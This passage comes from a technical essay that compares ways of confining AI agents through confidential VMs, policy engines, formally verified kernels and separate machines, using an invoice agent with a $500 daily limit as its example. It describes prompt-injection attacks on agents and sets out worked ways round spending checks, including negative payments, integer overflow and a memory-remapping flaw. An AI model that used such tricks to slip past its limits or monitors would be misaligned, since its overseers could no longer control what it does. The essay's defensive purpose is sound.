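The machines also have to notify each other when a message is waiting, and the host usually relays these signals. Abdollahi and colleagues changed the firmware to deliver them directly, which hid their delivery from the host's software and cut the median round trip from 38.5 to 9.9 microseconds. The workload still interacts with the host, for example when it reads the settings of its virtual devices, and the two could use the pattern of those accesses as a covert channel.

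### Placeholder credentials

The agent receives a fake key and uses it in its requests. The supervisor replaces it with the real one only when the request goes to an approved destination. If an injected email persuades the agent to publish its key, the attacker gets a useless string. An agent that found another way onto the network would have no working credentials.

The real key can still leak through the service that receives it. Some web services repeat a request's headers in their replies, and such a reply would give the agent the key. The company can reduce this risk with credentials that are useless if copied, such as a digital signature made with a private key that never leaves the supervisor's machine.

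Hiding the bank key isn't enough to enforce the $500 limit, however. Airlock's network policy approves requests by destination and type, not by payee or amount. If the policy lets the agent send orders to the bank, the supervisor will attach the real key to a $5,000 order just as it would to a $50 one. The company would have to run its payment check as another program in the supervisor's machine and forbid the agent from contacting the bank directly. Abdollahi and colleagues say that Airlock can be combined with policies on tool calls, and they exclude misuse of authorised services from their guarantee.

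### A log outside the machine

An attacker who also took over the supervisor's machine would control the policies and credentials, and Airlock would no longer prevent anything. Its designers wanted the record of earlier events to survive even that takeover.

A logging program in the supervisor's machine records which policies are in force, each decision about a file, each connection the agent requests, and each outgoing connection. Every record includes a hash of the previous one, so altering a record breaks the chain of hashes. The program groups the records into batches and sends a digest of each batch, with as many of the records as fit into 8 KiB, to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes or removes old ones. The ledger returns a signed receipt.

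HTTPS connections wait for that receipt because nobody can undo a connection once it has left. File accesses don't wait, and by default the program sends their records every two seconds. An attacker who takes over the supervisor's machine can therefore erase the last few seconds of records of file accesses, plain HTTP requests and name lookups. If the attacker deletes the local log, any records that didn't fit into a ledger entry are also lost, although the entry still shows how many there were. The program writes a record every ten seconds even when nothing happens, so an auditor can tell an idle agent from a stopped log.

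The log would record when the agent connected to the bank, but not how much it paid. An investigator would need the bank's own records to find the amount, and would also have to trust Microsoft's ledger.

Keeping the log outside doesn't protect the disk, so the host could still restore an old copy of the spending counter. Abdollahi and colleagues tried adding ShieldFS, a file system that detects rollbacks by registering each new disk state with an outside service. Even without the split into two machines, ShieldFS cut the speed of large reads from 112 to 14 MB per second. They attribute the slowdown to their test board, which had to do all encryption in software.

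### Twelve tasks on a development board

No processor with CCA was on sale when Abdollahi and colleagues did this work, so they measured performance on a Radxa Rock 5B+, a low-cost development board, with software that imitates CCA. The board's chip lacks the hardware checks that are supposed to keep the host out of protected memory. The experiments therefore give only a rough estimate of Airlock's speed on real CCA hardware, and they didn't test the hardware boundary.

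The workload was OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent, using OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol over the internet. It performed 12 tasks from a public benchmark, of which four relied mainly on the disk, four on memory and computation, and four on the network. It did each task six times with all of OpenShell in a single confidential virtual machine, and six times with Airlock's two machines. These are the mean times per task, without the outside log:

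| Part of the task | One machine (s) | Airlock (s) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the language model | 65.9 | 65.2 | −1% |
| Remote tools, such as web search | 4.3 | 5.5 | +28% |
| Local system time | 15.5 | 20.7 | +33% |
| Whole task | 85.7 | 91.4 | +7% |

Local work took a third longer, but the user would hardly notice because the agent spends most of its time waiting for the model. Turning on the log raised the mean task time by 4%, from 91.4 to 95.0 seconds, which was about 11% longer than on the single machine. A task opened an average of 14.6 new HTTPS connections, mostly to the model, and each waited about a quarter of a second for its receipt.

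The smaller differences are unreliable because the agent doesn't do a task the same way every time. The disk tasks finished 4% faster under Airlock, apparently because the agent took 7.7 steps on average instead of 8.7. Local time per step, which is a fairer comparison, rose by 28%. The 7% overhead comes only from splitting one confidential machine into two, since the baseline already ran inside one. Moving large amounts of data would add more overhead. In a separate test, throughput between the two machines was 51% to 70% lower than between two processes in one machine.

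Abdollahi and colleagues did not check whether the agent's answers were correct, so their experiment doesn't show whether Airlock made the agent worse at its job. This is worth testing because an agent that runs into unexpected refusals may give up or try something else.

### Omega: three privilege levels in one machine

Running two confidential machines for every agent would be expensive for a cloud provider with thousands of agents. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) reports that each machine takes about 18 seconds to boot and that AMD's SEV-SNP supports only about 500 on a server. The paper's system, Omega, runs many agents in a single SEV-SNP machine and uses the privilege levels inside it to isolate the enforcer from them.

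- Level 0, the most privileged, holds a small monitor. It measures the software as it boots and sets which memory the other levels can use.
- Level 1 holds the platform, which does all input and output, and the orchestrator, which starts agents and checks their actions against policy.
- Level 2 holds the agents and the language model, which uses a confidential GPU from NVIDIA.

An agent at level 2 can reach the network and the disk only by calling level 1. The design relies on the processor to stop the agent from accessing level 1's memory. But all the agents run at level 2, so the processor's privilege levels don't separate them from one another. Omega relies on page tables set up by the platform to do that, which is ordinary operating-system protection.

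Omega treats the cloud operator as hostile and doesn't trust models, tools or agents until it has measured them. After that, its threat model assumes that each component behaves as measured and excludes later compromise. This is a strange assumption for an agent, because measuring its code reveals little about what it will do after reading a malicious email. The rest of the paper, however, relies on the privilege levels to contain compromised agents, and one of its examples is a malicious agent that tries to plant a backdoor in a user's startup file.

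Omega does more than Airlock to protect stored data. It attaches a counter value to each entry in an agent's long-term memory so the platform can detect when the host restores an old copy.

### Omega's policies and the attacks on them

Omega applies its policies to tool calls and to messages between agents. A policy can restrict a call's destination, function and arguments, limit how many times the agent may call the function, or require the user's approval. Omega translates these rules for Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine, which checks each call before the orchestrator sends it on.

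A payment call includes the payee and the amount, so Omega can restrict both, which Airlock's network policy cannot do. Limiting the daily total is harder because the language has arithmetic and can count calls, but its published list of operations has no running sum of the amounts in earlier calls. The company could allow five payments a day of at most $100 each, provided that something reset the count every morning. This would keep the total within $500 but would also block a genuine invoice for $180.

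Bodea and colleagues tested the policies on a modified version of MCPSecBench, a collection of attacks on agents that use the Model Context Protocol. They wrote five types of attack, each with 20 user requests and a malicious instruction planted in the agent's context. In one, the user asks for a guitar, and the planted instruction is to always buy guitars in pairs. The agent used simulated tools and GPT OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Without a policy, 90% to 100% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the type, while none succeeded over ten runs with policies in place.

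This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers knew the attacks in advance and wrote a policy to forbid each one. For the guitar, the policy allows one purchase. They also left out attacks, such as poisoned tool descriptions, that they believe Omega prevents by design. The test shows that the policy engine enforces these rules on these calls, but not that a company would write the right rule before an attack. In a fifth type of attack, the planted text contains an instruction to add $1,000 to a transfer. The defence asks the user to confirm every transfer, so it works only if the user notices the wrong amount.

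The policies also didn't fully restore the agent's usefulness. The researchers counted how often the agent made the correct tool call:

| Model | No attack | Attack, no policy | Attack with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 99% | 71.2% | 81% |
| Qwen3-32B | 87% | 63% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 76% | 18.3% | 27.3% |

The policy helps a little because the agent gets an error message and can try again. But even the best model failed on about a fifth of the requests. An attacker who couldn't steal from the company could still keep many of its invoices from being paid.

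### Omega's speed, without its isolation

Checking a policy took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 1.67 seconds for a typical request to the language model. On WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on realistic websites, each turn was 5% to 20% faster than with a separate confidential machine for every agent, but 36% slower on average than with ordinary containers and an unprotected GPU. Starting an agent was 181 times faster than booting a confidential machine for it.

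However, the prototype does not yet isolate the privilege levels from each other, so all of these measurements, including the attack tests, come from a version without the boundary that is supposed to protect the enforcer. Bodea and colleagues estimate how much the boundary would slow the system by timing a switch between levels, which takes about 0.01 milliseconds. Because an agent calls the platform only twice per turn, they expect the switches to add at most 0.03% to the total time. The estimate is believable for the switches alone, but the remaining engineering could add other overhead. The attack tests also cover only agents that make bad tool calls, not agents that run hostile code against the orchestrator.

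### Separate machines or privilege levels

In Airlock, the agent has its own kernel, and an attacker who captures it still has to get past the supervisor. In Omega, every agent on the machine depends on the same platform, so a single bug there could expose all the agents' data and let an attacker rewrite all their policies. Airlock's agent-supervisor pairs are independent of each other as long as the hardware and firmware remain secure, so an attacker has to repeat the attack on each one.

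Omega has much lower overhead. When many agents ran in parallel, it used about a tenth of the memory that separate confidential machines needed. In Airlock's test, the supervisor's machine had one of the three processor cores and 1 GB of the 3 GB of memory, which is a lot for a program that is idle most of the time.

Airlock checks network connections and file operations, so it can run existing agents, including their shell commands, but it can only roughly determine what a connection is for. Omega is designed for agents that developers write for its own interface, which gives the orchestrator each tool call with explicit arguments.

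Neither prototype runs its full design on real hardware. AMD already sells processors with the privilege levels that Omega needs, but Omega's prototype doesn't use them. Airlock implements its separation only on emulated hardware, and it needs changes to the processor's firmware. Abdollahi and colleagues say that moving it to Intel or AMD processors would require the manufacturer's cooperation, and that AMD would be harder. As an alternative, they suggest nesting one virtual machine inside another on those processors, which would bring Airlock closer to Omega's arrangement.

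Separate machines seem the better choice for the invoice agent because the company has one agent and a valuable key, and a second machine is cheap compared with a stolen bank account. A cloud provider that starts thousands of short-lived agents an hour may have no practical alternative to sharing a machine, and would then have to secure the shared platform much more carefully.

### AgenTEE and the malicious agent

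*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with Airlock, uses much of the same technology to address a different problem. It is designed for an agent that runs entirely on a phone or similar device and whose code, language model and applications come from different companies. Each company wants to keep its material secret from the others and from the device's operating system. AgenTEE gives each component its own confidential virtual machine on Arm CCA. Each company checks its machine's attestation before sending it anything secret, and the machines communicate through memory that the operating system can't read.

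In the Airlock paper, Abdollahi and colleagues write that AgenTEE "does not consider malicious agents". AgenTEE's own threat model largely confirms this. It treats the agent's provider as untrusted, but the threat it describes is one party trying to learn another's secrets. AgenTEE is meant to stop a malicious agent from reading the model's weights or a bank key held inside a payment application, but it doesn't check the agent's requests against a policy. If the agent asked the payment application to send $5,000, AgenTEE would deliver the request intact. The application's developer could add a spending limit, which AgenTEE doesn't provide. The application would then itself be an executor in a TEE, which would be a reasonable way to build the invoice system.

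AgenTEE's overhead of less than 5.15% is measured against two ordinary processes on the same kind of emulated hardware that Airlock used. The experiment covered two simple agents, a chatbot and a trip planner, with two small language models. Each result is the median of nine queries. In the worst case, a chatbot query took 98.25 seconds instead of 93.45, an increase of 5.14%, and the model's own computation slowed by 6.57%. Compared with two ordinary virtual machines, the overhead was at most 2.52%.

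These queries were so slow because a small board was generating all the text. In three of the four combinations of agent and model, the median time for a whole query under AgenTEE was at most 0.03 seconds longer than the median for the model's computation alone. In the fourth, the trip planner with the larger model, the gap was about 4 seconds out of 485. The experiment measured only the exchange between agent and model. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of TEEs for agents, finds that much of the field's evidence comes from running language models privately, and considers it only partly applicable to an agent's memory, actions and coordination with other agents. AgenTEE's measurements are of this kind. They suggest that a company could hide a model on a phone without making it much slower, but they don't show how much time controlling an agent's actions would add.

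### What the three designs leave out

| | Airlock | Omega | AgenTEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary between agent and enforcer | Two confidential machines | Privilege levels in one confidential machine | No enforcer |
| Hostile host | Covered | Covered | Covered for the providers; the user trusts the device |
| Physical attacks | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Side channels | Some routes to the host closed, others remain | Excluded | Excluded |
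| Stopping or starving the system | Excluded | Excluded | Not addressed |
| Rollback of stored data | Needs an extra layer | Counters detect it | Not addressed |
| Misuse of permitted services | Excluded | Limited by the policy and the user's approval | Not addressed |
| Isolation during the tests | Emulated | Missing | Emulated |

Omega, AgenTEE and Airlock all exclude physical attacks, but the consequences differ. Omega's users have to trust a cloud provider to keep intruders and its own staff away from the hardware. AgenTEE is for devices that malicious users may control, and those users can open the case. If a model company puts its weights on such a phone, AgenTEE doesn't claim to protect them from physical attacks by the phone's user, who is one of the most likely attackers. Airlock has a similar problem when it runs on a laptop whose owner has a reason to tamper with the log.

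Misuse of permitted services is the most important exclusion for the invoice agent. If a listed vendor sends a padded invoice for $500, Airlock will allow the connection and Omega will allow the call, unless the policy's author or the user can independently tell that the invoice is wrong.

### Why the timings say little about security

A performance test measures how a system handles normal workloads, so it can miss bugs that an attacker could trigger with an input the designers didn't think of. If Airlock's supervisor had a bug that let a certain malformed request past the network policy, the 12 tasks would still take 91.4 seconds on average unless one of them happened to include that request. Running the same tasks a thousand times would make the average more precise but wouldn't help find the bug.

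Missing protection doesn't make a system slower, and often makes it faster. Omega's tests are the clearest example. Its prototype lacked isolation between privilege levels but still produced good timings, so a reader who overlooked the paper's description of the prototype could not have detected the gap from the results. Abdollahi and colleagues observed no stalls or faults on their board and expect Airlock to be compatible with real CCA hardware. That is reasonable evidence that the software works, but it doesn't show that the boundary is enforced, because an agent that never tries to cross the boundary would run smoothly without it.

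A more informative experiment would give skilled attackers full control of the workload's kernel and let them send any data to the programs on the other side of the isolation boundary. In Airlock, these are the device programs, the supervisor and the file policy engine, all of which have to interpret data from a hostile machine. Airlock's published evaluation measures speed, and its security case rests on how the firmware and supervisor are designed to behave. The argument is careful, but it assumes that the programs receiving the workload's data handle every input correctly.

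Bodea and colleagues used Tamarin, an automated tool for proving properties of security protocols, to analyse a model of Omega's attestation protocol. Assuming that the hardware's reports are genuine, they proved that a valid copy of Omega computed any result a user accepts, even if an attacker controls the network. The proof covers the protocol's messages but not the Python code of the orchestrator, which decides whether the agent may make a payment.

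## The case for proof: executors and isolation layers with machine-checked code

The proof of Omega's attestation protocol does not cover the Python code that approves or blocks a payment. Supporters of formal verification think this code needs a proof most. A TEE protects whatever program it contains, so an executor that parses "5,000" as 5 gets the same encrypted memory and valid attestation report as one that parses it correctly. Testing can find some such errors, but an attacker will look for an input that nobody tested, whereas a proof covers every input.

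The same argument applies to the isolation layer. The firmware and hypervisors that separate an executor from its workload are programs too, and researchers who tried to verify them found security holes.

### Specification, implementation, proof and proof checker

The specification describes what the program must do, and the implementation is the program itself. The proof is an argument that every possible run of the implementation satisfies the specification. A separate program, the proof checker, rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow.

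Programmers often write a function's specification as conditions that must be true before it runs and conditions that will be true afterwards. *VeriSMo* (Zhou, Anjali and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a key generator that must return a random key but always returns 123. It runs without errors and returns a value of the right type, but nobody could prove that it meets its specification.

In a proof assistant such as Lean, Isabelle or Coq, people guide the proof and a small kernel checks every step. A bug elsewhere in the assistant may block a valid proof but shouldn't let an invalid one pass. Verus, which Zhou and colleagues used, lets programmers write specifications inside Rust programs and leaves most of the reasoning to an automatic solver. This saves a lot of work, but the user has to trust more software.

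### The invoice rule as a theorem

Suppose the executor counts money in whole cents. Let V be the set of vendors' account numbers and p the total approved so far today, which starts at 0. A proposed payment is a pair (a, x), where a is an account and x an amount. The executor should allow it only if

a ∈ V, x > 0 and p + x ≤ 50,000.

If it allows the payment, it replaces p with p + x. Otherwise it leaves p alone. The theorem it should satisfy is:

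*For every set V and every finite sequence of proposals in one day, if (a₁, x₁), …, (aₖ, xₖ) are the payments that the executor allows, then every aᵢ is in V, every xᵢ is positive, and x₁ + … + xₖ ≤ 50,000.*

We prove by induction on the number of proposals that p equals the sum of the allowed amounts and is at most 50,000. Before the first proposal, p and the sum are both 0. A blocked proposal changes neither. An allowed one adds x to both, and the executor has just checked that p + x ≤ 50,000. The claim therefore holds after any number of proposals.

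The condition that amounts be positive is easy to forget. Without it, the theorem would require only that the allowed amounts sum to at most $500, and an executor that accepted negative payments could satisfy it. With $320 on record, the agent could propose a payment of −$300, bringing the total down to $20. The bank would presumably reject the order, but an executor that updates its record before paying would keep the lower total. The agent could then pay out another $480. The recorded total would be $500, which the theorem allows, but $800 would have left the account. A proof checker would accept the proof, because the mistake is in the specification.

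### A bug that ordinary tests would miss

Now suppose the specification is right, but the programmer stores p and x as unsigned 32-bit integers. These hold values up to 4,294,967,295, and in many languages a larger result wraps around, starting again from zero. With 32,000 cents on record, the agent proposes to pay a listed vendor 4,294,957,296 cents, or about $43 million. The true sum is 4,294,989,296, but the computer gets 22,000. This is under the limit, so the executor approves the payment.

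The account probably doesn't contain $43 million, but the recorded total has still dropped from $320 to $220, so the agent can spend $100 more than it should. By repeating this, it can keep spending all day.

No test with realistic invoices would trigger this bug. With $320 on record, only 32,000 of the roughly 4.3 billion possible amounts cause the wrap (about 1 in 134,000), so a thousand random tests would almost certainly miss it too. A tester would find the bug immediately, but only if they thought of overflow.

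Trying to prove the theorem would expose the overflow even if the programmer hadn't thought of it. The induction requires the computed sum to equal the true sum, which is false for large amounts, so the proof checker would reject that step. The programmer could fix this by checking x ≤ 50,000 − p instead. That subtraction can't wrap, because the proof has already established that p never exceeds 50,000.

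### Agenra runs the functions it proves

Agenra applies this approach to a general policy checker. Its proofs cover the same Lean functions that are compiled to check live calls, so there is no separate production version that could differ from the proved one. Python code passes each proposed call to this compiled core and runs the tool only if the core allows it.

Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues prove that every allowed action has the user's permission and falls within a separate ceiling set by the application, and that the use of each permission stays within its quota. If a policy allows messages only to an address from a company directory, the agent can't substitute another address. A human approval covers one exact call, and the agent can't reuse the approval even if the tool fails.

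These results assume that the application describes its tools correctly. In one experiment, the researchers registered a tool for deleting several objects but declared fewer effects than it had, and the core allowed a deletion that the policy did not mention. If someone compromises the directory, the core will enforce the wrong address.

Agenra's quotas also count uses of a permission, not dollars. A policy can restrict each payment to a range of amounts and limit the number of payments, but the published language can't keep a running total, and its model has no daily reset. The company would need the same workaround as with Omega, which is to allow only a fixed number of small payments. Agenra's theorems don't include the one the invoice executor needs, so the company would have to extend the core and prove the new part.

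Much of Agenra's evaluation concerns changes to policies. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 revisions of a small policy, of which 21 preserved every workflow that the old policy allowed and 30 broke at least one. The checks certified all 21 and none of the 30. Because the researchers wrote the revisions themselves, the perfect score doesn't show how well the checks would handle the mix of edits that real companies make.

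For questions that no theorem settles, Agenra can search every sequence of calls up to a chosen length. In a small model of supplier payments, a search of up to four calls took 81 milliseconds and found no violation. When the researchers widened the permission, the search found a forbidden payment, which they confirmed by running the same calls on the tools. But searches slow down quickly as the sequences get longer. For a task of sending one report, going from six events to eight increased the number of states from 66,575 to 12.3 million and the time from under a second to more than two and a half minutes. A proof by induction covers sequences of every length without a search.

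The core is fast enough for any agent. Workflows of three to five calls took 1.3 to 3 milliseconds in total, at most about twice as long as with an unproved Python version.

In tests with live agents, fixed attacks led an unguarded Qwen model to send a confidential report in 15 of 20 runs. Both Agenra (with an earlier policy) and a simple hand-written guard reduced this to 0 of 20, so the experiment doesn't show that the proofs made the agent safer. The experiment was unlikely to show this, because a proof is most useful against attacks that nobody has tried, and the researchers repeated four attacks they had chosen in advance.

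### Cedar: proving a model and testing the product against it

Cedar is Amazon's open-source language for authorisation policies. A Cedar policy permits or forbids a request based on who is asking, what action they want to take and which resource it affects. The policy feature of Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore service checks agents' tool calls against Cedar rules at a gateway before the calls reach the tools.

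*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a formal model of the Cedar policy language in Lean and proves properties of it, for example that Cedar denies a request unless some policy permits it, and that a policy that forbids a request overrides any that permit it. The developers wrote a separate program in Rust, for speed, to make decisions for customers. They test it against the model by generating many random policies and requests and checking that both give the same answer.

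*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) reports that proofs exposed 4 bugs, all in the component that checks policies for type errors, while random testing exposed 21 more in various parts of the system. Amazon therefore has good evidence, but not a proof, that the Rust program matches the proved model.

Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests, so the invoice executor would have to keep the day's total itself and supply it with each request. A company could then write this rule:

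```
permit (principal, action == Action::"Pay", resource)
when { resource.listed && context.amount > 0 &&
       context.total + context.amount <= 50000 };
```

This rule is safer because it permits small payments rather than forbidding large ones. In Cedar, an addition that overflows causes an error, and Cedar ignores any policy that produces an error. If the company permitted all payments to listed vendors and added a rule forbidding totals above 50,000, an amount large enough to cause an overflow would make Cedar ignore the second rule and allow the payment. With the rule above, the same error means that no policy permits the payment, so Cedar denies it. Cedar follows its specification in both cases, but a policy author who doesn't know how it handles errors could lose the protection.

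### seL4: a proved kernel

An attacker who controls the kernel can steal the bank key, however good the policy checker is. Researchers in Australia built seL4, a small operating-system kernel, so that they could prove it correct. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C behave only as an abstract specification allows, so no program can crash the kernel or take it over through a buffer overflow as long as the proof's assumptions hold. The work exposed more than 140 defects in the C code that testing had not found.

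Later proofs built on this result. seL4 controls access through capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that let a program use particular memory or communicate with particular programs. The integrity theorem guarantees that a program can't change data unless its capabilities allow it. A confidentiality theorem guarantees the same for reading data, but doesn't cover leaks through timing. For some processors, researchers have also proved that the compiled machine code matches the C code, so the compiler doesn't have to be trusted.

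For the invoice agent, the company could run the workload and the executor on seL4 and give the workload only one capability that leads outside, a channel for sending proposals to the executor. The integrity theorem would then protect the executor's memory even if the agent took over the whole workload. This protection depends on the company distributing the capabilities correctly, because seL4 would enforce whatever distribution it was given. The proofs also assume that the hardware and the startup code work correctly.

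seL4 is also much less than a complete operating system. It has no file system or network software, so these have to run as ordinary programs on top of it, usually without proofs. seL4 can confine the damage from a bug in one of them. A hijacked network program, for example, could delay the executor's encrypted messages to the bank but not read or alter them.

### VeriSMo and the page that came back

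VeriSMo, from Microsoft Research and two universities, is a module that manages memory and holds keys at the highest privilege level of a SEV-SNP machine. Zhou and colleagues wrote it in Rust and proved that it behaves as specified, that it doesn't leak its secrets, and that neither the host nor the guest operating system can read or alter its private memory.

This is harder than proving an ordinary program, because the hypervisor can interrupt the module at any moment and rearrange physical memory. Zhou and colleagues first modelled the processor and proved that no action by the hypervisor can break the protection, as long as the module follows certain rules whenever it uses a memory instruction. They then proved that the module always follows those rules.

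The proof exposed a flaw that AMD's own module also had. Suppose the module holds the bank key in a physical page of memory, and an attacker controls both the guest operating system and the hypervisor.

1. The guest asks the module to make one of the guest's own pages, G, shared with the host. The module does so and records the change.
2. The hypervisor takes the physical page that contains the bank key and assigns it to address G.
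3. The guest asks the module to make G private again. The module accepts the page and gives the guest access to it, on the assumption that it is the guest's old page.

The guest can now read the bank key. The processor would detect the problem only when the module next tried to use the key at its original address, which is too late. A lock that prevents other processors from changing the same records doesn't help, because the hypervisor doesn't need the lock.

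The fix is to erase the page after accepting it and before giving it to the guest. The attack then destroys the key but doesn't reveal it. Zhou and colleagues reported the flaw to AMD in May 2023, and AMD fixed it. An early version of a successor project that reused much of AMD's code still had the bug.

An ordinary test would probably miss this, since an honest hypervisor returns a normal page. Rust's safety checks couldn't catch it either, because they don't cover what a hypervisor does to physical memory. Verification exposed it because the proof had to cover everything the hypervisor could do.

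### The firmware behind Arm CCA

Airlock and AgenTEE rely on the trusted firmware in Arm CCA to keep protected machines apart. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), including researchers at Columbia University and engineers at Arm, verified an early prototype of this firmware in *Design and Verification of the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture*.

The proof compares the real system, where all machines and the hypervisor share the same hardware, with an ideal one in which each protected machine has its own memory and processor registers. It shows that a protected machine reads the same data on both systems, so a hypervisor that can't reach a machine's data in the ideal system can't reach it in the real one either. Six rules describe the exceptions, such as the few registers that a machine uses to pass requests to the hypervisor.

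With this approach, a reader has to study only the description of the ideal system, about 200 lines, to know what the proof guarantees. The firmware's complete specification is much longer, but a mistake in it can't weaken the security guarantee, because the proof connects the code all the way to the ideal system.

The work exposed several bugs, which Arm's developers confirmed. The most serious was that the firmware did not clear certain registers before returning control to the hypervisor, so fragments of a protected machine's data could leak. In another case, the firmware checked a memory page's status before running a protected machine but did not check it again before reusing the page afterwards, by which time another processor could have changed the status.

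The proof doesn't cover about 600 lines of startup code or the cryptographic library. Li and colleagues also exclude side channels, physical attacks and denial of service. Wu, Xiong and colleagues later applied another verification tool to components of the firmware (*Verifying components of Arm Confidential Computing Architecture with ESBMC*, 2024). They report that it found places where the code did not meet its specification, and warn that a single tool may miss bugs.

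The theorem can also stop applying when the firmware changes. Airlock alters the CCA firmware so that two protected machines can share memory that the host can't reach. None of the six rules allows this, because the ideal system gives every machine exclusive memory and lets it share only with the untrusted side. Extending the theorem to Airlock would require adding a rule for this kind of sharing and proving the changed firmware against it.

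### The Nitro Isolation Engine

AWS now uses a partly verified hypervisor commercially. The Nitro Isolation Engine is a small component of the hypervisor on AWS servers with Graviton5 processors, and InfoQ (2026) reported its general release in June 2026. Saidi explains in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the rest of the hypervisor can reach a customer's memory, registers and devices only through this component. AWS can therefore focus its proofs on it.

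According to Saidi, a distinguished engineer at AWS, the proofs show that the verified operations match their specification, never fail with a runtime error or misuse memory, and protect each virtual machine's private data from unauthorized reading or changes. In an abstract for a 2026 conference on theorem proving, Becker, Chong and colleagues report that the models and proofs total about 330,000 lines of Isabelle.

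The proofs cover the main operations for creating, running and removing virtual machines, and some of the code that handles processor faults. They don't yet cover managing devices or virtual interrupts, so AWS's description of Nitro as "the first formally verified cloud hypervisor" is broader than what has been proved. The proofs also assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. AWS says it plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs, but until then customers can't check for themselves what the theorems state.

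A company that runs its executor on one of these servers still has the hypervisor in its TCB, but has more reason to trust it than if AWS had only tested it.

### What a proof costs

| System | Code in the proof | Size of specifications and proofs | Also trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | 8,700 lines of C | About 200,000 lines | C compiler, assembly and startup code, hardware |
| Arm CCA prototype | About 3,700 lines of C and assembly | 20,600 lines | Startup code, cryptographic library, hardware |
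| VeriSMo's core | 3,205 lines of Rust | 4,897 lines, plus 5,382 for the model of the processor | Verus, Rust compiler, hardware |
| Nitro Isolation Engine | Not published in these accounts | About 330,000 lines | Rust compiler, hardware, operations not yet covered |

The totals aren't strictly comparable, because the projects proved different properties and counted different things. Still, the ratio of proof to code seems to have fallen from about 23 lines of proof per line of C for seL4 to about 3 per line of Rust for VeriSMo's core, even with the processor model included. This is partly because Rust's compiler already checks much of what a C programmer would have to prove about memory. Zhou and colleagues can recheck all of VeriSMo in about six minutes.

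Labour is the largest expense. Klein and colleagues put the proof of seL4 at about 20 person-years, of which about 11 were specific to the kernel and the rest went into reusable methods and tools. Few companies would spend that much to protect $500 a day, but one team can prove a kernel or a hypervisor for thousands of companies to use, so each company would pay only for the proof of its own executor. The theorem about invoices is short enough that a specialist could probably prove the core of the program in days.

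Somebody also has to maintain the proof. Columbia Engineering's *New computing architecture protects sensitive private data* lists adapting proofs after every software update as one difficulty of these methods. This can delay an urgent repair. If the company's developers find a bug in the executor, they have to choose between running the repaired version without a proof and running the faulty one until the new proof is ready. Adding a vendor doesn't require a new proof, because the theorem holds for every list V.

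### PerMIT and the distance between a model and a running program

A proof covers only what is described to the proof checker. For Agenra, that includes the functions that check live calls. For other systems, it is a model, and the running program may behave differently from the model.

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) protects an agent's long-term memory against planted text. Anything from a web page or a tool stays hidden from the main model until a person or a second model confirms the exact text. The paper proves that every argument reaching a sensitive tool was either typed by the user or confirmed by the user, byte for byte, for that tool. The proof for a single user has been checked in Lean.

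The guarantee applies to "interface-conformant executions", runs in which the surrounding software follows the formal interface. That software must correctly record where each piece of text came from, keep stored text unchanged, and show the user exactly the bytes that will go to the tool. If a bug labels an account number from a malicious web page as something the user typed, the theorem still holds for the interface that Jiang and colleagues specified, but the attacker's account number can reach the payment tool without confirmation.

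The theorem's guarantee is also limited, because a confirmation covers a value and a tool but not the other arguments of the call. If the user confirms a payment of $40 to one vendor and another of $400 to a second, the agent can then pay $400 to the first vendor, and can do so again the next day. Jiang and colleagues state this limit. The company would still need an executor to enforce the daily total.

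### Bugs in verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested three formally verified research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or give clients wrong results.

None of the bugs was in the protocols that the developers had proved. Eleven were in the unproved code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system. Three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. One tool treated a crash of the prover as a successful proof. In another case, the code that packed a client's request into a message let the client insert an extra command, which the verified part then carried out correctly.

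A sceptic could reasonably conclude that a proof moves the bugs into its assumptions, where an attacker can exploit them just as well. Supporters of verification reply that knowing where to look is a large advantage, since the next bug in an unverified program could be anywhere. A proof's assumptions form a fairly short, written list, and a company can direct its testing and review at them. Fonseca and colleagues built testing tools that did this and could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

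I find the reply mostly convincing for bugs in connecting code, which testers can reach. It is weaker for specifications, because a tester who misunderstands the rule in the same way as its author will accept the wrong behaviour.

The parsing bug would be in the connecting code of the invoice executor. The theorem above concerns pairs of accounts and amounts, so it doesn't cover the code that reads the agent's message or the code that writes to the bank. If the executor reads "5,000" as 5 and orders a payment of $5, it underpays a vendor but does not break the limit. If it checks the number 5 but forwards the original text, the bank pays $5,000. To exclude this, the company should prove that for any sequence of incoming messages, the bytes the executor sends order payments totaling at most $500 when read by the bank's rules. The proof would then cover the parser and the code that writes the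 order. The company would still have to describe the bank's rules correctly, and only the bank can confirm those.

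## The case for ordinary separation: an executor on another machine

A proof about the executor's code assumes that nobody has taken over the machine it runs on. Either a TEE or a second computer can support that assumption. If the agent runs on one server and the executor on another, an attacker who takes over the agent's entire server gets neither the bank key nor access to the vendor list.

Running the executor on a separate machine needs no special processor, and it prevents several attacks that a TEE doesn't. When the executor runs in a TEE on the agent's server, whoever controls the host can restore an old spending counter, move the clock or freeze the executor until after midnight. The agent can't do any of these things to a machine it doesn't control. The simplest remedy for a rolled-back counter is to keep the running total on a second machine, and a company that has such a machine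 might as well run the whole executor there.

A small second server also costs much less than the one that Jin and colleagues needed for their enclave.

The separation works only if the agent can't log in to the second machine, directly or through something the two machines share. An administrator's password saved on the agent's server would let an attacker in. So would a management tool that installs software on both machines, if the attacker could control it from the agent's server.

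### How aiAuthZ handles a request

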